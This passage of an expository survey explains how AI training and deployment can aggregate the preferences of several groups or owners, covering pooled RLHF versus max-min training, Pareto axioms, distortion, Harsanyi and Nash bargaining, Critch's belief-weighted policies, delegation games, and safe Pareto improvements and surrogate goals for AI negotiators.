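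When only survival counted, the plain weighted sum gained 32.9 points of survival score and the stay-close method gained 1.3, so the constraint seems to have prevented most of the gain. However, a score of 97.7 would require at least 97.7 per cent of patients to survive, and only about 86 per cent of those in the records did. Much of the apparent gain may come from errors in estimating the effects of treatments that doctors rarely gave. Satija and colleagues warn that these estimates are only a proxy for what would happen in a hospital, and they don't claim that any of the policies is ready for use. The lower-bound method scored 65.95, which is also the score they report for the doctors on one set of test patients, so the method probably just kept the old policy in this case.

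The equal-weights rows suggest that the loss in survival under the no-decline rule depends a good deal on the selection rule. The same no-decline rule was compatible with a survival score of 86.8, yet the stay-close method reached only 66.1 when only survival counted. With no weight on rare treatments, the policy gained nothing by exceeding the floor on that objective, and a small estimation error could take it below. Satija and colleagues had to keep ε at 0.01 to prevent this. With equal weights, the policy stayed far from the floor and ε could be large. On these estimates, a hospital that cared only about survival would therefore have done better on survival by giving rare treatments equal weight.

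A policy near the floor can also pass or fail depending on how the analyst estimates its results. With all the weight on survival and ε at 0.1, the policy passed under one standard estimator, with a survival score of 73.7 and a rare-treatment cost of 12.3. A second estimator gave a cost of 13.8, which fails because it is slightly above the doctors' 13.6.

The constraint and the second objective together made the recommendations less aggressive. In 722 of the 750 states, the doctors' most common choice was to give no vasopressors. A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those states, often in large doses, while the stay-close policy with equal weights recommended them in 93. An earlier approach deleted rare treatments from the data, but this can discard valuable ones. When Satija and colleagues deleted every treatment that appeared fewer than 100 times in a state, a policy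 trained only for survival scored 11.3, compared with 66.0 for the doctors. Keeping those treatments in the data and penalising them with a separate reward produced a score of 86.8.

### Pooled feedback as a hidden weighting

The hospital's objectives were explicit, and each had its own reward. When companies retrain language models, they often combine the preferences of many people into a single reward before anyone can check who gains and who loses. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to score the preferred replies higher, and further training pushes the language model towards replies with high scores. The reward model normally assumes that a person chooses reply x over reply y with probability

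σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and r is the score. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each reply one score, as if a single person had made all the comparisons.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out what the model learns when the comparisons come from groups that disagree. If group g supplies a share η_g of the comparisons and prefers x to y with probability p_g, then x wins in the pooled data with probability

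η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …

and the reward model fits that average as well as it can. Each group's share of the feedback therefore acts as its weight, even if nobody intended it to. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how far the result falls short of the best model for a given group. The limit rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more unusual. But a group can fall far short of its own best model and still be better off than before the retraining.

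Suppose that 80 per cent of the feedback comes from people who choose a detailed reply over a short one three times in four. The other 20 per cent choose the short reply nine times in ten. On the reward model's scale, the majority values a detailed reply about 1.1 (ln 3) more than a short one, and the minority values it about 2.2 (ln 9) less. In the pooled data the detailed reply wins 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 62 per cent of the time, so its reward is about 0.49 higher.

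Pooling averages how often people choose a reply, which only imperfectly reflects how much they care. If the minority chose the short reply 99 times in 100, a detailed reply would lower their utility by 4.6 instead of 2.2, but its share of wins would fall only to 60.2 per cent. The pooled reward would still be higher for detailed replies. A weighted sum of the two groups' utilities would be higher for short ones, because 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 4.6 is −0.04.

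### The penalty for leaving the reference model

RLHF also discourages the new model from departing too far from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. It maximises

E[r] − κ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r] is the expected pooled reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and grows as they diverge. The number κ sets the strength of the penalty.

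If the reference model in the example gives detailed and short replies equally often and κ is 0.25, the retrained model gives detailed replies about 88 per cent of the time. The majority gains 0.41 on average and the minority loses 0.83. A stronger penalty reduces the minority's loss, but no finite κ eliminates it, because retraining always makes the reply with the higher pooled reward more likely.

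The penalty is zero for the reference model, so a model that maximises this objective must have at least as high a pooled reward as the reference model. But this guarantee applies only to the aggregate, and Satija and colleagues considered that kind of guarantee inadequate. The reward for any one group can still be lower than it was under the reference model.

The penalty can even favour the more harmful of two changes. Suppose a third kind of reply gives a short summary followed by the details, and the reference model writes it about once in a thousand replies. In the next table, whichever of the two original replies a group likes less scores 0 for that group. The summary-first reply scores 0.7 for the majority and 1.4 for the minority.

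| Policy | Majority | Minority | Total (weights 0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| Always detailed | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Always summary-first | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Highest total that passes the no-decline rule | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Highest minimum score | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Highest minimum gain over the reference | 0.73 | 1.28 | 0.84 |

Always giving the summary first would make both groups better off, but its divergence from the reference model is ln 1000, or about 6.9. Always giving detailed replies would leave the minority with no benefit, yet its divergence is only 0.69. The penalty depends on how unusual the new replies are, regardless of who benefits from them. The no-decline rule would allow the first change and forbid the second. If we ignore the penalty, following the rule lowers the weighted total by only 0.03 in this example.

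### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward model for each group and training the language model to maximise the lowest group's expected reward, minus the usual penalty. Their algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the language model for that group.

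*MPO* (2025) relates max-min training to the weighted sum. Ordinary multi-objective training fixes the weights on the groups' rewards, while max-min training in effect uses whichever weights make the total lowest. In the example, those weights are about 0.78 for the majority and 0.22 for the minority, very close to the population shares of 0.8 and 0.2. But a weighted sum that uses the population shares selects detailed replies every time and leaves the minority with nothing.

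Max-min training doesn't guarantee that each group does as well as before. In the table, the policy with the highest minimum score lowers the minority's score from 1.10 to 0.86, because the minority scored higher than the majority under the reference model. Comparing the two groups' scores also means little, because the zero of each group's scale is arbitrary and moving it could change which group counts as worst off.

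The designers could remove both problems by subtracting each group's expected reward under the reference model, so that max-min training maximises the smallest gain. The reference model has a gain of zero for every group and has no penalty, so the best policy's smallest gain, minus its penalty, must be at least zero. Because the penalty cannot be negative, no group's estimated reward falls under that policy. The last row of the table shows the result without the penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues don't make this subtraction, so their method aims for a high minimum reward without setting a separate floor for each group.

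Their experiments nevertheless show how often pooled training leaves a minority worse off than before. In the smaller experiment, they used GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. The majority, who gave 80 per cent of the feedback, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred concise ones. Pooled training made the reviews very positive but did not make them concise, while max-min training made them both positive and concise.

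The larger experiment retrained Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on feedback from two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the majority had ten times as many users as the minority, a single reward model predicted 71.6 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to judge, from each group's point of view, whether the retrained model's replies were better than the original's. In the next table, a figure below 50 per cent means that the group usually preferred the original model. Each cell gives the majority's figure first and the minority's second, except in the row marked 1:1, where the groups were the same size.

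| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Pooled training with unequal groups lowered the minority's win rate below 50 per cent in eight cases out of nine. Max-min training kept all six groups above 50 per cent, and the majorities' win rates were at most about one point below their best under pooled training. The test used only 50 instructions, so a win rate such as 49.4 per cent is weak evidence by itself, and the annotators and the judge were both language models. A win rate also measures how many replies a group prefers but not by how much, so a group could win more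 often than it loses and still be worse off on average.

### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

A pooled reward can also contradict a preference that every group shares. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward models against a version of Pareto optimality for rankings, which requires the model to rank one reply above another if everyone prefers it. A language model that writes the reply everyone likes less, when it could have written the other, is not Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense either.

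They prove that common training methods fail this test when the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of a reply's features. The theorem covers a wide range of loss functions (the formulas that training minimises), including the one for the Bradley–Terry model. It holds even if every person ranks all the replies.

The proof uses six replies with two features each. Three of them, a, b and c, have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them a, b, c and the minority ranks them c, b, a, so the same majority prefers a to b, b to c and a to c. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the three replies equally spaced rewards, with a highest and c lowest. The first feature, with values 2, 1 and 0, matches this spacing exactly, so the second feature gets a weight of zero.

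Each of the other three replies is a near-copy of one of the first three. The copy of c has very slightly less of the first feature and, by an even smaller amount, more of the second. Everyone prefers the copy to c, the minority because they dislike the first feature and the majority because they care so much about the second. But the pooled reward gives a positive weight to the first feature and almost none to the second, so it ranks c above the copy.

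The failure arises when people disagree and the reward model is restricted to a particular form. If a reward model can give each reply any score, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimous preferences. But such a model could not score replies that nobody has compared, and reward models are needed to score new replies.

Ge and colleagues give a rule that passes. It considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce, and excludes any that contradict a unanimous preference. It then fills the places from the top down, each time choosing the reply that beats the most others by majority vote, among those the remaining rankings allow. They also prove that no linear rule can pass if it uses only the results of majority votes, so the exclusion step is necessary. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing training methods.

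Later work has looked for less drastic fixes. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters. Pareto optimality is then violated when a reply that is less helpful and more toxic than another earns a higher reward. They ask whether richer reward models or different comparison data would prevent this, and propose designing the dataset to recover Pareto optimality while keeping the usual training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead allows some slack for each reply and looks for the smallest amount that satisfies the conditions.

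All of this protects people only where they agree. In the two-group example, the groups disagree about whether detailed or short replies are better, so a reward model can pass Ge and colleagues' test and still favour detailed replies at the minority's expense.

### How much average utility training can lose

One might accept losses for some groups if average utility rose, but pooled comparisons don't guarantee that either. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of a training method as the worst-case value of

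best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

The best achievable value is the highest value any policy can reach while staying as close to the reference model as training requires. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more reliably users choose what they prefer.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user supplies only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority with utility 1 for one reply and 0 for all others, while everyone else has a tiny utility for all the others and 0 for that one. They choose the sizes so that every comparison comes out even. For instance, let β be 4.6, so that people choose their worst reply over their best only 1 per cent of the time, and let the minority be 1 per cent of users. The special reply has an average utility of 0.01 and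 the others have about 0.0043, but the data look the same for every reply. No method can identify the better one, so none can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy that the training allows, without fitting a reward model. When β is 4.6, it always achieves at least 43 per cent of the best average utility. The distortion of RLHF is at least roughly β for large β, even with no limit on how far the model may move from the reference. With a limit on that distance, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper bound if the two replies in each comparison need not be drawn independently.

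The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the model writes. Suppose β is 4.6 and 4 per cent of users have utility 1 for reply B and 0 for replies A and C. The other 96 per cent have utility 1 for C, about 0.22 for A and 0 for B. Nearly all comparisons involve C, but the reference model almost never writes C and splits its replies between A and B.

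Reply B beats C in about 4.9 per cent of comparisons, mostly because a few users like it very much, and A beats C in about 4.6 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B slightly higher than A. Since the penalty keeps the model away from C, training moves it to B. This raises the pooled reward but leaves most users worse off, and average utility falls from about 0.12 under the reference model to 0.04. With A, it could have risen to about 0.21.

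Nash learning would choose A, which wins about 70 per cent of direct comparisons with B. This raises average utility by about two-thirds compared with the reference model, but the minority's utility falls from about 0.5 to almost zero. Gölz and colleagues measure performance against the best achievable average, so their guarantee doesn't ensure that each group does at least as well as under the reference model. It also doesn't rule out a fall in the average, because the reference model may already achieve more than the guaranteed 43 per cent of the best. They describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population, and leave measures of fairness to later work.

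### A separate floor for each group

None of the three approaches to language models, by Chakraborty, Ge and Gölz and their respective colleagues, requires every group to do at least as well as under the reference model. Designers could add this requirement by adapting the hospital methods. They would treat each group's reward as an objective and the reference model as the old policy, and accept a new model only if every group's estimated reward, after an allowance for error, was no lower than under the reference model.

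The allowance would be largest for the smallest groups, because they supply the fewest comparisons. Their floors would therefore be the hardest to verify and the most likely to block a release. Dividing users into many groups would make this worse, as the tests with more than 17 objectives suggest. Designers could collect extra feedback from small groups, because under this rule, unlike in pooled training, a group that supplies more of the data does not get more weight.

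The rule would also preserve whatever advantages the reference model gives. If the reference model in the two-group example already gave detailed replies every time, the majority would start at 1.10 and the minority at 0. Switching to the summary-first reply would raise the minority's score by 1.40 and lower the majority's by 0.40. The strict rule would forbid this switch, and a rule with a margin would allow it only if the margin exceeded 36 per cent of the majority's starting score. Max-min training would move towards the summaries, because it does not prevent the majority's score from falling below its starting level.

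## One AI built for two owners who hold different beliefs

The groups whose feedback trains a language model want different things from it. People who share an AI may also disagree about facts. A couple might buy a household robot together, several companies might run one security system, or two countries might jointly deploy a very powerful AI. The owners have to agree on a policy before they know what will happen, and each judges it by their own expectations.

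### When the owners agree about the facts

If the owners assign the same probabilities to everything, Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 applies. Mongin (1994) gives a compact statement of it. Each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility. The joint ranking, which here would be the one the AI follows, does so too. And whenever every person is indifferent between two prospects, the joint ranking is also indifferent. It follows that the joint utility for two owners has the form

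U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + b

where a₁, a₂ and b are constants.

Under the last assumption, two policies with the same pair (U₁, U₂) must rank equally, so the joint utility can depend only on that pair. If the AI tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies, each owner's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two policies, and so is the joint utility. Only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves averages in this way.

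The theorem barely restricts the weights. If the joint ranking only has to be indifferent between two options when everyone is, the weights can be zero or negative. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) explains that a stronger Pareto condition makes them all positive. They are also unique if each person has a preference between some two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between. Even then, their size depends on the arbitrary scales of the utilities, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that nobody can fix the weights independently of the utility functions they apply to. A joint ranking with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions as well as one with equal weights does.

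It is also unclear what the utilities measure. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that the theorem may not support utilitarianism at all unless the utilities are connected to well-being. The philosopher John Broome calls this the standard objection. The objection matters less to two owners who only want a policy they can both accept, but they still have to choose the weights.

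### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that an AI with fixed weights can fail both owners when their beliefs differ. Let Eⱼ[Uⱼ; π] be the utility that owner j expects from policy π, calculated with that owner's own probabilities Pⱼ. Pareto optimality here depends on these expectations, so each owner judges a policy by his or her own beliefs. Because the AI can randomise between policies at the start, every Pareto optimal policy maximises

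w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

for some weights w₁ and w₂.

These starting weights never change. What changes is how much each owner counts once the AI has seen something. Suppose the AI makes one observation, o, and then takes an action, a. Owner j's expectation at the start is a sum over the possible observations:

Eⱼ[Uⱼ; π] = Σ Pⱼ(o) · Eⱼ[Uⱼ | o, a]

where a is the action that π prescribes after o. Each observation therefore contributes the following term to the weighted total:

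w₁P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a]

The action after one observation does not affect the terms for other observations, so the AI maximises the total by maximising each term separately. After observing o, it must therefore act as if each owner's weight had been multiplied by the probability that owner assigned to o, giving weights of w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o). Only their ratio matters, so they can be rescaled to add up to 1.

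Suppose the owners start with equal weights, and the AI observes an event that the first owner gave a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the owner's probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. A second observation with the same probabilities would move the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06. If the second observation had the probabilities reversed, the weights would be equal again. An owner who gave zero probability to something that happens loses all weight, and no later evidence can restore it.

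*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the result for any number of steps. The AI must judge how well an action serves each owner by that owner's own beliefs, updated on what the AI has seen, and must give more weight to the owner whose beliefs predicted the observations better. The weights change by the same arithmetic as Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. If the owners share beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum. Critch admits that it is a little counterintuitive for the AI to give more weight to an owner's wishes because that owner predicted accurately. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) builds a simple agent of this kind and studies its behaviour in a simple environment.

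### A bet on the colour of a cake

Both 2017 papers use the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. In Critch and Russell's version, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

| The robot's policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
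|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Always give it to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Always give it to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Give it to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

The last policy is in effect a bet, and both owners prefer it to splitting the cake. A robot with a fixed weight r on Alice's utility cannot carry it out. The robot gives the whole cake to Bob if r is below 1/3, splits it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to Alice if r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it is indifferent between two divisions and could choose between them based on the colour, but one of the owners would still expect at most 20.

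If the weights start equal and follow the evidence, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure, a red cake would raise her weight to 0.6, giving her the whole cake would score 18, and the robot would split it. The bet is worth making only if both are more than two-thirds sure.

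### Before and after the evidence

Suppose that Alice and Bob would have shared the cake equally without the deal. When they sign, Bob expects to gain 7 points, but if the cake is red, he gets nothing and is 20 points worse off than without the deal. The deal is a Pareto improvement according to the owners' expectations at signing, but one of them will end up worse off than without it, whatever the colour of the cake.

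Alice and Bob agree on the policy only because they assign different probabilities to a red cake, and their expectations can't both be right. If the true chance of a red cake is q, Alice gets 30q on average and Bob gets 30(1 − q). For both to do at least as well as with half a cake, q would have to be at least 2/3 and at most 1/3. Whatever probability an outsider assigned to red, they would expect the bet to yield a total of 30, compared with 40 for splitting the cake.

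Critch's theorem assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and doesn't want to revise their own view. Critch concedes that this is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't. She would then treat his opinion as evidence, and might accept a lower weight in exchange for his information. If talking brought them to the same probability, neither would want the bet any more. It therefore seems reasonable for the owners to share what they know before the AI's weights start to depend on who was right.

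The loser of a bet may also back out of the deal. Critch and Russell think that making such bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, if the parties stay willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Designers could protect the deal by guaranteeing that, once the colour is known, each owner gets at least as much by staying as by leaving.

Suppose leaving is worth 10 to either owner, and they must decide whether to leave before the robot acts. If the cake is red, the robot could toss a coin between giving it all to Alice and splitting it equally. Alice would then expect 25 and Bob 10. If the robot does the reverse for a green cake, each owner expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 at signing, which is less than they expect from the bet but more than they get from an equal split. If leaving were worth 20, only the equal split would satisfy both owners once they knew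 the colour.

### Fallbacks and Nash's solution

Pareto optimality alone is a poor criterion for finding a policy that both owners will accept. As Critch observes, an AI that maximises one owner's utility and ignores the other's is Pareto optimal, but two nations would be unlikely to agree to build it. Each owner has a fallback, which is what he or she expects to get if the talks fail (negotiators call it the best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The fallback is a natural baseline because an owner who expects less than that from the deal will refuse to sign. Critch's theorem does not include fallbacks, so a designer who ignores them when picking weights may choose a policy that one owner rejects.

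Suppose the Pareto optimal outcomes are all the ways of dividing 10 points of utility between two owners. Every division has the same equal-weight sum, so maximizing that sum doesn't favor any of them. If the weights differ even slightly, maximizing the weighted sum gives all 10 points to the owner with the larger weight. Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly to make the frontier curved, so that each choice of weights would lead to a single division. The owners would still have to agree on the weights.

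The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950. Among the outcomes that put neither owner below the fallback, choose the one with the highest value of

(U₁ − b₁) × (U₂ − b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the fallbacks. With fallbacks of (0, 0), the product is highest at (5, 5). With fallbacks of (6, 0), the owners have only 4 points to gain by agreeing. The product is highest when they share those equally, which gives (8, 2). On this frontier, the first owner always gets 5 + (b₁ − b₂)/2, as long as the two fallbacks total no more than 10.

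Nash's rule makes the same choice whatever scale each owner's utilities are measured on. Multiplying one owner's utilities by 10, including the fallback, multiplies every product of gains by 10, so the choice stays the same. The rule also supplies the weights that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify. If the owners' gains at the chosen point are g₁ and g₂, that point also maximises a weighted sum with weights 1/g₁ and 1/g₂. These weights come from the fallbacks and the shape of the frontier, so nobody has to compare one owner's utility with the other's.

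Owners with different beliefs may be unable to agree on anything, because each may overestimate what it would get without a deal. Suppose two countries can share an AI and divide 10 points, or race to build their own, with the winner getting all 10. If each is 70 per cent sure of winning, each expects 7 points from racing, so no division of 10 points satisfies both. If they agreed on the odds, their expected points from racing would total 10, and some division would satisfy both. The two countries are overconfident in the same way as Alice and Bob, but here their overconfidence prevents a deal that both might otherwise have accepted.

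Owners may also exaggerate on purpose. Critch notes that Alice has a reason to overstate her fallback so that Bob will agree to give her a higher weight. Under Nash's rule, an owner whose true fallback is 0 gets 8 points instead of 5 by convincing the other owner that it is 6.

### When a fallback is unjustly low

A fallback measures what someone can get alone, which may depend on past wrongs. Suppose the two owners' fallbacks would be (6, 4), but the first owner cuts off the second's supply of computer chips, which changes the fallbacks to (6, 0). Nash's rule then gives (8, 2) instead of (6, 4), so the first owner gains 2 points from the blockade. The first owner would still gain if the blockade also lowered their own fallback by a point, because (5, 0) leads to (7.5, 2.5). The no-decline rule protects the second owner no better, because from (6, 0) it allows every division that gives the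 first owner at least 6, including (10, 0).

The designers could calculate the division as if the blockade had never happened. This would give (6, 4), and the first owner could do no better by leaving. But the correction works only if neither owner would gain by leaving. If the designers decided that a fair starting point was (3, 3), Nash's rule would give (5, 5), and the first owner would refuse because leaving is worth 6. The second owner would then get nothing and would have preferred the unfair (8, 2). The same limit applies to a hypothetical baseline, such as a lottery over which owner controls the AI.

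The owners' actual fallbacks determine which deals they will sign, but don't have to determine how they share the gains. Within the range that both will accept, the designers can favour the second owner, who was wronged, by giving the first owner 6 or just above. Doing more for the second owner would require changing the fallbacks themselves, for example by ending the blockade.

An equal-weight sum gives neither owner a reason to attack the other's fallback, but it might select a policy that the stronger owner will not accept. Critch worries mainly that the owners will then build separate, competing AIs, perhaps in an arms race that leaves each side less time to make its own system safe. Safe Pareto improvements, a family of proposals for AI negotiators, would make conflict less harmful if talks fail.

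### A separate AI for each owner

How bad that fallback is depends on how well separate AIs work together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this in a model where each person, called a principal, hands all decisions to their own AI agent. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road, and congestion makes the outcome worse if both choose the same road.

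| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so without cooperation both take it and each gets 3. Their total is highest, at 8, when they take different roads, but this is not a Pareto improvement because the car on the beachfront gets only 2. Tossing a coin to decide which car takes the autobahn gives each an expected payoff of 4, which is better for both.

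Either way of separating the cars is a Pareto improvement for the passengers, partly because the first passenger prefers the beachfront and the first car does not. But the passengers' total is 6 if the first car takes the autobahn and 10 if the second does, while the cars' total is the same either way.

Better alignment would not remove this gap entirely. Sourbut and colleagues prove that if the agents achieve their own highest total, and each ranks outcomes as its principal does, the result is Pareto optimal for the principals. This is because the agents' total is then a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with positive weights. But the weights may be unequal, so the principals' total may fall short of its maximum. Suppose one outcome gives the principals (10, 2) and another gives them (5, 6). The first agent's utility equals its principal's, and the second agent's is three times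 its principal's. The agents' totals are 16 and 23, so they choose the second outcome, although the principals' totals are 12 and 11. The two totals are sure to be highest for the same outcome only if every agent's utility is on the same scale relative to its principal's.

Principals can do far worse when their agents are aligned with them but don't cooperate with each other. Sourbut and colleagues construct a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and play rationally, yet the principals lose nearly all of the welfare they could have had. In randomly generated games, the principals' average welfare rose with both the agents' alignment and their ability to cooperate, though alignment mattered more in the smallest games.

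Sourbut and colleagues treat successful cooperation as mutual gain, perhaps relative to what would happen without it. Weights then describe which Pareto optimal outcome the agents reach. The weights might come from the principals' instructions or from the rates at which the agents exchange goods, and Sourbut and colleagues stress that neither source has to be fair. However, their formal measure of the agents' ability to cooperate uses total welfare, which can rise while one party loses. If the passengers' payoffs were the same as the cars', cooperation that maximised the total could leave one passenger with 2 instead of 3. To rule this out, principals would have to give their agents a minimum payoff for each person as well as a total to maximise.

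## AI negotiators that replace costly conflict

When each owner has a separate AI, the AIs may fail to agree, and any conflict that follows harms the owners. A safe Pareto improvement reduces that harm without settling who should get what. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who delegate bargaining to representatives, such as AIs. The owners jointly change their representatives' instructions, and the change is safe if every owner ends up at least as well off as under the old instructions, however the representatives would have played the original game. Each possible outcome under the old instructions is therefore a separate baseline for the no-decline rule.

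### Replacing one outcome

Suppose two AIs bargain over something worth 8 points in total. If both insist on the larger share, the result is a conflict in which each owner loses 8 points. Otherwise one AI gives way, and the owners get 6 and 2. The owners now tell their AIs to bargain exactly as before, as if conflict still meant losing 8 points each, but to carry out an agreed substitute worth 1 point to each owner whenever they would have fought.

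| Outcome of the bargaining | Probability | Default payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 50% | −8, −8 | 1, 1 |
| Second AI gives way | 25% | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
| First AI gives way | 25% | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Expected payoffs | | −2, −2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If the probability of conflict is p, each owner gains 9p on average. The owners don't need to know p or which AI is more likely to give way, because neither fact could make the change harmful.

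An improvement in expectation is a weaker requirement. If the AIs always split the 8 points equally, each owner gets 4 instead of the expected −2. But the equal split isn't safe, because the first owner loses 2 points whenever the talks would have ended at (6, 2). Overconfident owners might also reject every division of the points, like the two countries that each expected to win an AI race. Replacing the conflict would still help them. If each is 90 per cent sure that the other's AI will give way and expects conflict otherwise, the replacement raises what each expects from 4.6 points to 5.5.

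Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the owners can't or won't assign probabilities to how their representatives will play. Games like this one have several equilibria (combinations of strategies that neither side would want to leave on its own), and game theorists have no accepted way to predict which one the players will reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to anyone who must choose which game other people will play.

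A planner who maximised the sum of utilities could secure 8 points every time, compared with an expected total of 5 after the replacement. But the sum would not determine who gets the larger share. The owners could also safely get all 8 points by replacing conflict with (4, 4), if they could agree on that split and it did not encourage their AIs to insist.

In other games, no safe improvement reaches the highest total. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one in which the representatives might end up at (4, 0) or (0, 4), although they could jointly achieve (3, 3). If they reach the two lopsided outcomes equally often, each owner expects 2 points and would do better with 3 every time. However, any alternative to (4, 0) that is better for one owner is worse for the other. A safe improvement must therefore leave that outcome unchanged, even though (3, 3) totals 6 and (4, 0) only 4.

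### Telling the AIs to play a different game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country can send an army or only its leader, and can demand the desert or not. If both send armies and demand it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one of two armed countries demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. Two unarmed countries face the same payoffs, except that if both demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1. If only one country is armed, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. A commission told to do its best for its country will therefore always raise an army.

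Both parliaments could instead forbid their commissions to raise armies, and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same choices and payoffs as in the armed game. Where they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country gets 1. The other outcomes are unchanged.

This argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option if another is better whatever the opponent does, and that removing the worse option doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Neither assumption implies that there would or wouldn't have been a war. Each parliament also tells its commission to leave the army at home only if the other commission has a matching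 instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Without this condition, either country could gain by invading its unarmed neighbour.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an AI so that other parties will threaten it instead of something the owner cares about. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls such a goal a "honeypot". *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work as the original one, and carrying it out would still cost her $100, but it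 would not harm Bob.

If both threats work equally well, Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless one. Bob could make his AI slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, though this could backfire if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that Alice may have private information that makes the original threat better for her. Bob can compensate by making the surrogate threat more attractive, but this weakens his bargaining position.

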